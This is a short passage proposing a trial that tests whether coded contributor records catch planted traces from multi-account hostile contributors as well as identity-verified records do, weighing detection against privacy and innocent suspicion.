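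A trial could compare coded records with records tied to verified identities by having testers pose as hostile contributors with several accounts. The organisers would measure how many planted traces reviewers recovered with each kind of record and how many innocent people came under suspicion. A separate team would try to identify contributors from the coded traces alone. If reviewers recovered nearly as many planted traces using codes as using verified identities, companies would have little justification for collecting identity documents. If attackers regularly escaped by switching accounts, a vendor could justify checking identities when contributors join, though it still wouldn't need to store the documents with the traces.
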